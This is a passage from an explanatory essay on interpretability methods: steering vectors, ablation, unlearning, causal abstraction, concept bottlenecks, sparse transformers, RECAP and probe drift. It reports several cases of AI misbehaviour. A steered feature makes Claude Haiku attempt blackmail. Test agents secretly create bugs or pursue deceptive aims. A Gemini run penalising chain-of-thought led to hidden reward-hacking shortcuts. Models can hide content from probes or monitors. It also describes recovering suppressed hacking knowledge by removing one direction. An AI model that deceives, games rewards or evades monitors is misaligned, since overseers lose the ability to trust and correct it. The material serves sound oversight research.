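h − (v·h)v = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

and reduces it to zero. Researchers can also swap in the amount from another input. If that input's activation is g = (1, 4), which contains 3.8 units, the swap gives

h + (v·g − v·h)v = (3, 1) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 1.96)

None of these operations affects a feature at right angles to v. The reading along (0.8, −0.6), for example, stays at 1.8. But if the model also stores a feature along (1, 0), which overlaps with v, its reading rises from 3 to 4.2 under steering and falls from 3 to 1.44 under ablation. Many features overlap a little in a crowded residual stream, so intervening along even a correct vector changes other features too.

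The strength of the push can also depend on the activation, as in h + (s·h)v, where the list of weights s determines how hard to push. Ablation is the case where s = −v. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, recently improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by rewriting some of its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit amounts to steering, although a widely read blog post had presented it as a new kind of programming. The small model often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra built a direction from short made-up texts with and without repetition. These texts worked much better than the model's own answers would have. The edit pushes activations along that direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation. The arithmetic would be the same even if nobody knew what the vector was for.

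### Separating a real effect from damage

Any large enough push changes what a model writes. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, shows how easily such pushes produce striking results. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. When they pushed one neuron up, for example, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, it said it was someone or something other than an AI.

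After so many attempts, some replies are bound to look meaningful, but someone who had tried only that neuron might have concluded that it represents smallpox. The library also used a single prompt, so it can't show whether the neuron has the same effect with other prompts. It lists this limitation, and reports that under strong pushes about a third of replies change when inputs are merely grouped differently on the processor, though 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when rerun.

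One control experiment is to add random vectors instead. If the engineer's vector cuts the share of answers with invented refund policies from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and random vectors leave it near 20, the effect depends on the vector's direction. If random vectors also cut it to 5 per cent, perhaps because the model can no longer discuss refunds at all, most of the effect comes from damage to the model.

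The random vectors must be as long as the one under test, since a longer push does more harm. In the library, the first push for every neuron was 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, to match sizes across neurons. Weaker pushes were tried if the reply was incoherent.

Random vectors are a rather lenient control, though. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random vector of length 10 typically adds only about 0.16 units along any one feature, so it may have little effect just because it barely changes any feature the model uses. A stricter control is to test other directions the model does use, such as features that look similar to the one under test.

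Researchers also need to test on prompts that played no part in choosing the vector or its strength. Suppose they try 14 strengths that all work equally well, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.2. The highest-scoring one will then look about 0.34 better than it is. Fresh prompts remove that error, but if they are all of one kind, they don't test whether the vector works on other kinds.

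### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses. Each method could use these examples.

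They then gave the steered model everyday instructions. A judge model assigned each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and changing the 1 to a 0 gives 0. The researchers chose each vector's strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

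They also tested the methods that can detect a concept in text. Each method's detection score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small edit to the activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning a small addition to the weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
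| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest on both models. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while none of the vector methods improved much. Making a vector stronger always made the model worse at following instructions.

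The probe detected concepts about as well as any method in the table but was nearly useless for steering. A probe only has to find a direction that separates the examples, and the model's later layers may make little use of that direction. Similarly, choosing sparse autoencoder features for their detection accuracy made steering slightly worse. Reliably finding a representation therefore meets the first requirement for control but may not help with the others.

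Sparse autoencoders have done better in later work. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features score nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Much of the poor result in 2025 may therefore have come from bad labels, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. Prompting still scores well above LoRA in the table.

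Prompting can't control a representation that nobody can name, however, because there is nothing to write in the prompt. Fine-tuning is possible if someone can collect examples of the behaviour. AxBench doesn't measure how well steering works on unnamed representations, since all its concepts came with descriptions, which the judge needed for scoring.

### Vectors from traits, words and neurons

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, using a method that starts from a description of a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure turns the description into contrasting cases, and the vector is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens it, which can help if fine-tuning has given a model a trait its developers didn't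 want. Developers can also monitor how strongly the vector appears in the model's activations.

Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists often use to describe personality, and found that they could combine the vectors by adding them. This gives developers fairly fine control over several traits at once. But this control depends on translation, because someone has to describe the trait before the procedure can begin.

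Building steering vectors from single words takes less work but is more limited. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026), a personal project on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, built them from the Jacobian lens's directions for a few related tokens. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing everything in capitals, but were unreliable for complex ones that a few words don't capture. This was one informal test on one model, but the result is unsurprising. Vectors built from words are probably least reliable for the representations that are hardest to name.

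Steering with neurons requires no training examples. Each neuron already adds its own output vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons that steered about as well as trained methods, using the passages that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions, and the words that the neuron promotes. The method therefore still relied on words to find the right neuron among hundreds of thousands. The persona library shows the alternative, which is to push every neuron and observe the effects.

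### Predicting which features steer

Testing every feature on every task would take far too long, so it helps to predict which ones will have an effect. In Anthropic's May 2026 experiment, where only one of two "green" features changed the model's answer about grass, the researchers used the connections between features to predict this. They calculated how strongly each feature feeds later ones and gave more weight to pairs that tend to be active together, which reduces the influence of accidental connections.

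These connections were the most useful information when Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which of several similar-looking features would steer. With only the texts that activate each feature, its average score was 0.457, where 0 is perfect. Adding the words that a feature directly promotes hardly helped, but adding its downstream connections instead improved the score to 0.381. The best score, with all three kinds of information, corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1 in a group of four, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The method is still far from good, and the test covered only ten groups.

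In a more worrying example, the researchers compared several desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that looked alike. Only one had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others seemed to lead to features for talking about it. The model normally recognises the simulated blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Adding that one feature made it attempt blackmail, while adding any of the others did not.

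The approach might also help with a representation that nobody can name. If an unnamed feature mainly affects familiar features for refusing requests, an engineer can guess what it does without knowing what it tracks. This would work only if the downstream features had good labels.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually judge it by how poorly the model answers questions about the subject afterward. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about hacking, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

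*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When choosing between A, B, C and D, some of the models were right only about 25 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before the training.

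The training seems to have hidden the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity works like a trigger that disrupts the computation. With two methods of this kind, K-FADE and CUT, such text shifts the activations in one consistent direction. Ablating only that direction, as described above, raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

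Other models appear to reach the answer about halfway through and suppress it near the end. In these models, the training had strengthened some neurons that are active on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, or by a factor of hundreds with one method. Resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to the top in several of the 23 models.

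A model may rank an answer first without being able to use it in an attack. But earlier evidence suggests that people can extract such knowledge. In 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level.

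These developers knew exactly what they wanted to control and had a clear test for it. But they took a low score on multiple-choice questions to mean that the model had lost the knowledge, when its answers had only been suppressed. Suppression may be enough if people can use the model only through a company's website. But anyone who can download its weights can undo the suppression, in some cases by removing one direction.

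### When the mapping does the work

Successful interventions can also mislead researchers about how a model works. Many interventions rely on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories with no connection to what happens inside the network. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm.

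*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard example. A model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango. The next sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this stores whether the first or the second person is giving, then outputs the other person's name. If someone replaces the stored value with the one from a sentence where the first person gives, the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

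To make the matching change in the network, researchers train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. They treat some of these numbers as the stored fact, replace them with the corresponding numbers from the other sentence, and apply φ in reverse to get an activation that the network can continue from. The score is the percentage of cases in which the network then gives the algorithm's answer. If φ is only a rotation, this procedure replaces the amounts along certain directions with those from the other sentence, as in the two-dimensional example.

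Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm that solves the task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- There is a finite or at least listable set of possible inputs.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

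These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model, although some can fail. Roughly speaking, every input has its own activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after the change, and move the activation to a place that makes the network give that answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, although the map computed the answer.

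This also happened in experiments on Pythia language models of four sizes, using a flexible map made from a small neural network. On the task with names, the score reached 100 per cent for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect score throughout training.

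One reply is to restrict the map φ. The theorem doesn't apply if φ has to be linear, and the linear scores matched what the models could do much more closely, coming near to perfect only for the fully trained model. A restricted map can therefore fail, which makes success informative again.

Sutter and colleagues accept this, but point out that some representations are not linear, so a linear map would miss them. Yet allowing more flexible maps brings back the original problem, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility is too much. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been doing some of the task themselves.

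Testing on inputs that differ from the training inputs is a better safeguard, because it doesn't assume anything about how the model stores information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it scored poorly. The map had learned facts about particular names instead of how the model works. A random split, which put the same names in both the training and test sets, had not revealed this.

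Steering with one fixed vector is much less likely to supply the result itself, because the vector is the same for every input and can't encode a separate answer for each one. Methods that produce a new vector for each case can supply the result more easily. These include edits made through the explanations of a natural language autoencoder, where a whole language model turns the text into a vector.

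### A vector that works, with no account of when it will fail

Even a single vector can have effects that testing didn't reveal. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), one vector steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. At one length, for example, it makes the model's answers negative in tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

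Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for exactly these effects, so one could object that they are artificial. Vectors from averages or sparse autoencoders might behave better, and persona vectors do seem to add up sensibly. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, and that vectors trained by optimisation usually steer better than the others, which gives people a reason to use them. Although the experiments don't show that such surprises are common, they do show that an engineer who has tested a vector at strength 4 can't assume that strength 8 gives more of the same, or that two vectors that are each safe alone are safe together.

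An engineer who knows what a vector means has some idea of which problems to test for. Suppose an engineer adds a vector without knowing its meaning, and the model no longer attempts blackmail in any simulation. The vector may make the model less willing to harm people, or it may make the model more convinced that the situation is fictional. Both would give the same result in the simulations, but in real use the second might lead the model to treat a genuine emergency as a story. Without knowing what the vector means, the engineer would have no particular reason to test how the model responds to emergencies.

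More tests help only up to a point. If a vector works in 1,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. Over a million uses, that still allows almost 3,000 failures. The estimate holds only if real use resembles the tests, and fine-tuning or a new version of the model could change what the vector does. Similarly, doctors could not have predicted from aspirin's long record in other patients that it was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link after about 80 years of using the drug.

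In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate any given direction in another model. Anyone can check such a text by running it through the model under study, which isn't possible with a description in words. The texts activated 89 per cent of sparse autoencoder features that Feng had kept out of training. They also revealed what hidden triggers in fine-tuned models produce, and did so more often than a search through existing text.

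For an unnamed vector, this could find inputs that nobody had thought to test. But it only finds what activates a direction, and two directions can respond to the same text and have different effects, as with the "green" features. So the engineer would still have to run the model on each new kind of input, with and without the vector, and could rule out only the failures she had thought to measure.

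## Training models so that their representations stay readable

Most of the methods so far leave the model unchanged and improve the tools used to read it. Developers can also try to train a model whose representations people can read. This can make reading easier, but it usually takes more computing power or makes the model less capable.

### Concept bottlenecks

An early example is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As Dingeto explains, all the information in such a model has to pass through named concepts. The network turns an input x into a score for each concept on a list that people have written, then works out its answer y from those scores alone:

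c = g(x), y = f(c)

Suppose a network grades arthritis from knee X-rays by first scoring each X-ray for bone spurs, a narrowed joint and hardened bone. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, a doctor can see that the grade rests mostly on bone spurs. If the "spur" is only a mark on the film, the doctor can set that score to zero and get a new grade.

Someone has to choose the concepts and label examples of them, and the network loses anything useful that the list leaves out. A new concept has no score of its own, even if people could learn it. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, whether the first score is 0.90 or 0.93 might depend on the patient's age. Dingeto warns that a network could route its computation around the part that people monitor, and cites two 2021 studies of these models. Sun and colleagues built a version for language models in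 2025, but a general-purpose model would need a list covering almost everything people write about.

### Rewarding a good translation

A proposal on an online AI safety forum does without the list. It would train a model together with two translators, one that turns the model's representations into human terms and one that turns them back. It borrows two standards from machine translation. A translation is adequate if it preserves the meaning, and fluent if it looks like something a person would produce. With written language as the human side, training would minimise something like

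task error + λ₁‖h − R(V(h))‖² + λ₂ × (how unlikely V(h) is as human writing)

where V(h) is the text for activation h, R turns the text back into an activation, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two penalties. A natural language autoencoder has similar parts, but its training leaves the target model unchanged. Here the model's own weights would also change, which should favour representations that go into ordinary language without much loss.

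Either standard is easy to meet alone. A translator could write every activation as a string of ones and zeros, which would keep all the information but be unreadable, or it could write readable prose unrelated to the activation. The hope is that a strange representation will fail at least one of the two standards. The proposal also suggests sometimes replacing the activation with its back-translated copy, so that the model does badly at its task if the translation loses information the task requires.

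The proposal lists several problems. The translators might both learn to use "red" for blue and "blue" for red, like the private codes that Dingeto found. One second of processing might take an hour to read, and limiting the length of the text would also limit what the model can think. Developers hoping for another discovery like AlphaGo's move 37 might then remove the limit.

The proposal came without experiments, but Dingeto has since tried something close to the adequacy term alone, by training small models to move their activations towards the reconstructions. At every strength tested, the models lost content that probes could previously read, but predicted text as well as before. Models can reduce the reconstruction error by dropping content that the descriptions miss. If an activation is (3, 4) and its description conveys only the first number, the reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared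 error of 16. A better translator would reduce this error, but so would a model that set its second number to zero. Replacing activations with their reconstructions might discourage this, but it would protect only the content that the model needs for its task.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted how a model's parts connect, without restricting which concepts it could form. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few numbers in the residual stream, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept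 over many of those numbers.

To measure the benefit, the researchers used 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer with high probability when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model was relying on it.

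The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the matching closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result passes a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat ones, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They knew where to look for a failure because they understood what the circuit computed, and the engineer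 with an unnamed vector lacks that understanding.

These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even the main part of the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find for someone who didn't know the task.

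A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero ones individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also have a preliminary method for using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with simple maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest building sparse partners for narrow subjects such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a large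 model does.

Sparse connections mainly help people read familiar concepts that a model encodes in an unfamiliar way. They could also help with a concept that nobody can name, because a neuron with five connections is easy to trace even without a label. But Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and removing connections would not make a simple description possible.

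### Keeping chosen content readable

Dingeto proposes a much cheaper method called RECAP, which keeps only chosen content readable. It adds small prediction heads to the model during training. Each head works like a probe on one layer's activations and has to predict a known fact about the text, such as whether the word "forest" has appeared. Training adjusts the model and the heads together to minimise

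L_LM + w × L_heads

where L_LM is the model's usual error in predicting the next token, L_heads is the error of the heads, and w sets how much the heads count. An ordinary probe has to make do with the activations it gets. Here the model's weights also change so that the heads can do their job.

Dingeto first tested RECAP on the artificial stories that had revealed private codes. An ordinary model partly discards a story's place and object once they no longer help it predict the text. With RECAP, newly trained probes read the chosen content perfectly in all five runs, and L_LM rose by only 0.001 nats. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.001 makes p about 0.1 per cent lower. Natural language autoencoders trained on these models described the chosen content correctly almost every time, without private codes.

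The next test continued training Pythia-160M on ordinary text, with heads that had to detect whether particular words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. The probe's score in the table is the chance that it ranks a passage containing a word above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Words covered by the heads | w | Rise in L_LM (nats) | Fall in p | Score of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
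| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.064 | 6% | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 1% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 13–18% | 0.97–0.99 |

In the balanced versions, finding a rare word counts for more. Without this correction, the heads for 512 words got a low error by almost always predicting "absent", and new probes showed that the representations had not become easier to read. Low error in the heads is therefore poor evidence of readability.

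The drop in performance for 64 balanced words is too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words it is substantial. Some of the difference may come from w, which was ten times larger in the 512-word run. The model's limited space is probably also a factor, since each activation has only 768 numbers. Larger models have more space, but Dingeto did not test any.

Only content that the developers choose in advance becomes readable. In all eight runs with heads on Pythia, words outside the chosen set were no easier to read than in the ordinary model. RECAP also needs correct answers to train on, so it can't be used for a concept that nobody has identified.

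A model may not use the content that can be read from its representations. When Dingeto replaced the relevant activations in models trained this way, their behaviour hardly changed. A model could encode which words have appeared only so that the heads can read them, and use other activations to produce its output. An overseer could then read the encoded words accurately without learning anything about why the model acted as it did.

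The heads also have to stay in use during fine-tuning. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without them, the score of newly trained probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84, and by step 2,000 it was only slightly above the ordinary model's. Using the heads on every tenth step kept the score at about 0.87. Since developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, they would have to keep using RECAP through both stages.

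### Probes that go out of date

A probe can stop working even when the information it reads is still in the model. Dingeto trained probes on partly trained models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 steps the probes did little better than chance, because the models had changed how they stored the same information. For example, a probe that reads the first number in an activation will fail if training moves the feature to the second number.

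An affine map repairs this. It multiplies the new activation by a table of numbers A and adds a constant list b, to approximate the activation that the old model would have had:

h_old ≈ A h_new + b

Dingeto fitted A and b by running both versions of a model on the same text and collecting about 7,000 pairs of activations. This required no labels. The map restored the probes in all nine cases, including six where the two models had started from different random weights. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the models had also stretched and mixed some directions. Duan reported the same kind of drift and repair in 2026 on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

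This matters for any developer who monitors a model with a probe and then updates the model. If a deception probe stops firing after an update, the model may have become more honest, or the probe may be reading the wrong directions. Developers can check by saving activations from the old version and fitting a map between the old and new activations. The map helps only if the information is still readable in the new model. When Dingeto removed the RECAP heads, even newly trained probes had trouble reading some content, so a map could not have recovered it.

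### Training what a model would say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues try to change the words a model reasons with by training what it would say if interrupted. They call this counterfactual reflection training. The method follows from their account of the J-space, the part of an activation made up of words the model is disposed to say. If a model reasons with those words, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment.

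The researchers started with 10,000 tasks from the environments used for Claude's reinforcement learning. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each task, interrupted it at a random point and added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the same model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to give that answer without them. They trained it only on the words of the answer, so it was never directly trained to behave better in the task itself.

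The researchers tested the result in two situations where nobody asked for a reflection. In one, the model had to write a progress report as an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. In the other, the model's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. A grader scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. The table also shows the effect of removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become stronger in training.

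| Test | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" now appeared in the readout before the model wrote anything. In the first test, removing the directions for these words undid nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on them. The second test is less clear, because removing the directions made both models more dishonest. The trained model's advantage over the original only fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must come from something else.

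The method therefore changes behaviour partly through representations that people can read, which is useful for oversight, but it may also make those representations less informative. In a model without this training, "honest" in the readout is a sign of what the model is processing. After the training, the word may appear in any situation that resembles the training examples, so an overseer would need to check that the representation behind it still affects the model's behaviour.

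### Training against a readout

Penalising a bad intention that developers can read in a model during training risks hiding the intention without removing it. Google recently saw this with written reasoning, when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task properly, to a model's chain of thought as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

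This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run, where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Overseers have little readability to lose. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

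The same problem can arise with activations. If training penalises a high reading on a deception probe, the model can lower the reading by being less deceptive or by storing the same information in a form the probe doesn't detect. Dingeto cites earlier work in which optimisation did make activations uninformative to monitors.

A model can act on a reason that it leaves out of its text, but any information that later layers use must be somewhere in the activations. Developers can therefore train a new probe after training the model with the penalty, and Dingeto cites a 2025 study by Wehner and Fritz in which this made the penalised property detectable again. Developers have no comparable way to recover a sentence that the model never wrote. A new probe still needs labelled examples, though, and it may fail if the information has taken a more complicated form.

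The training reward also matters. Google's penalty rewarded the absence of certain words, so a model could do well by saying nothing. RECAP rewards correct answers to questions about the text, and a model gains nothing by making those answers harder to read. This method depends on knowing the correct answers, and nobody knows them for questions about what a model intends. A developer who trains on guesses instead is again rewarding whatever scores well on the probe. A probe used in training also gives a poor measure of the result, so Dingeto scored RECAP with new ones.
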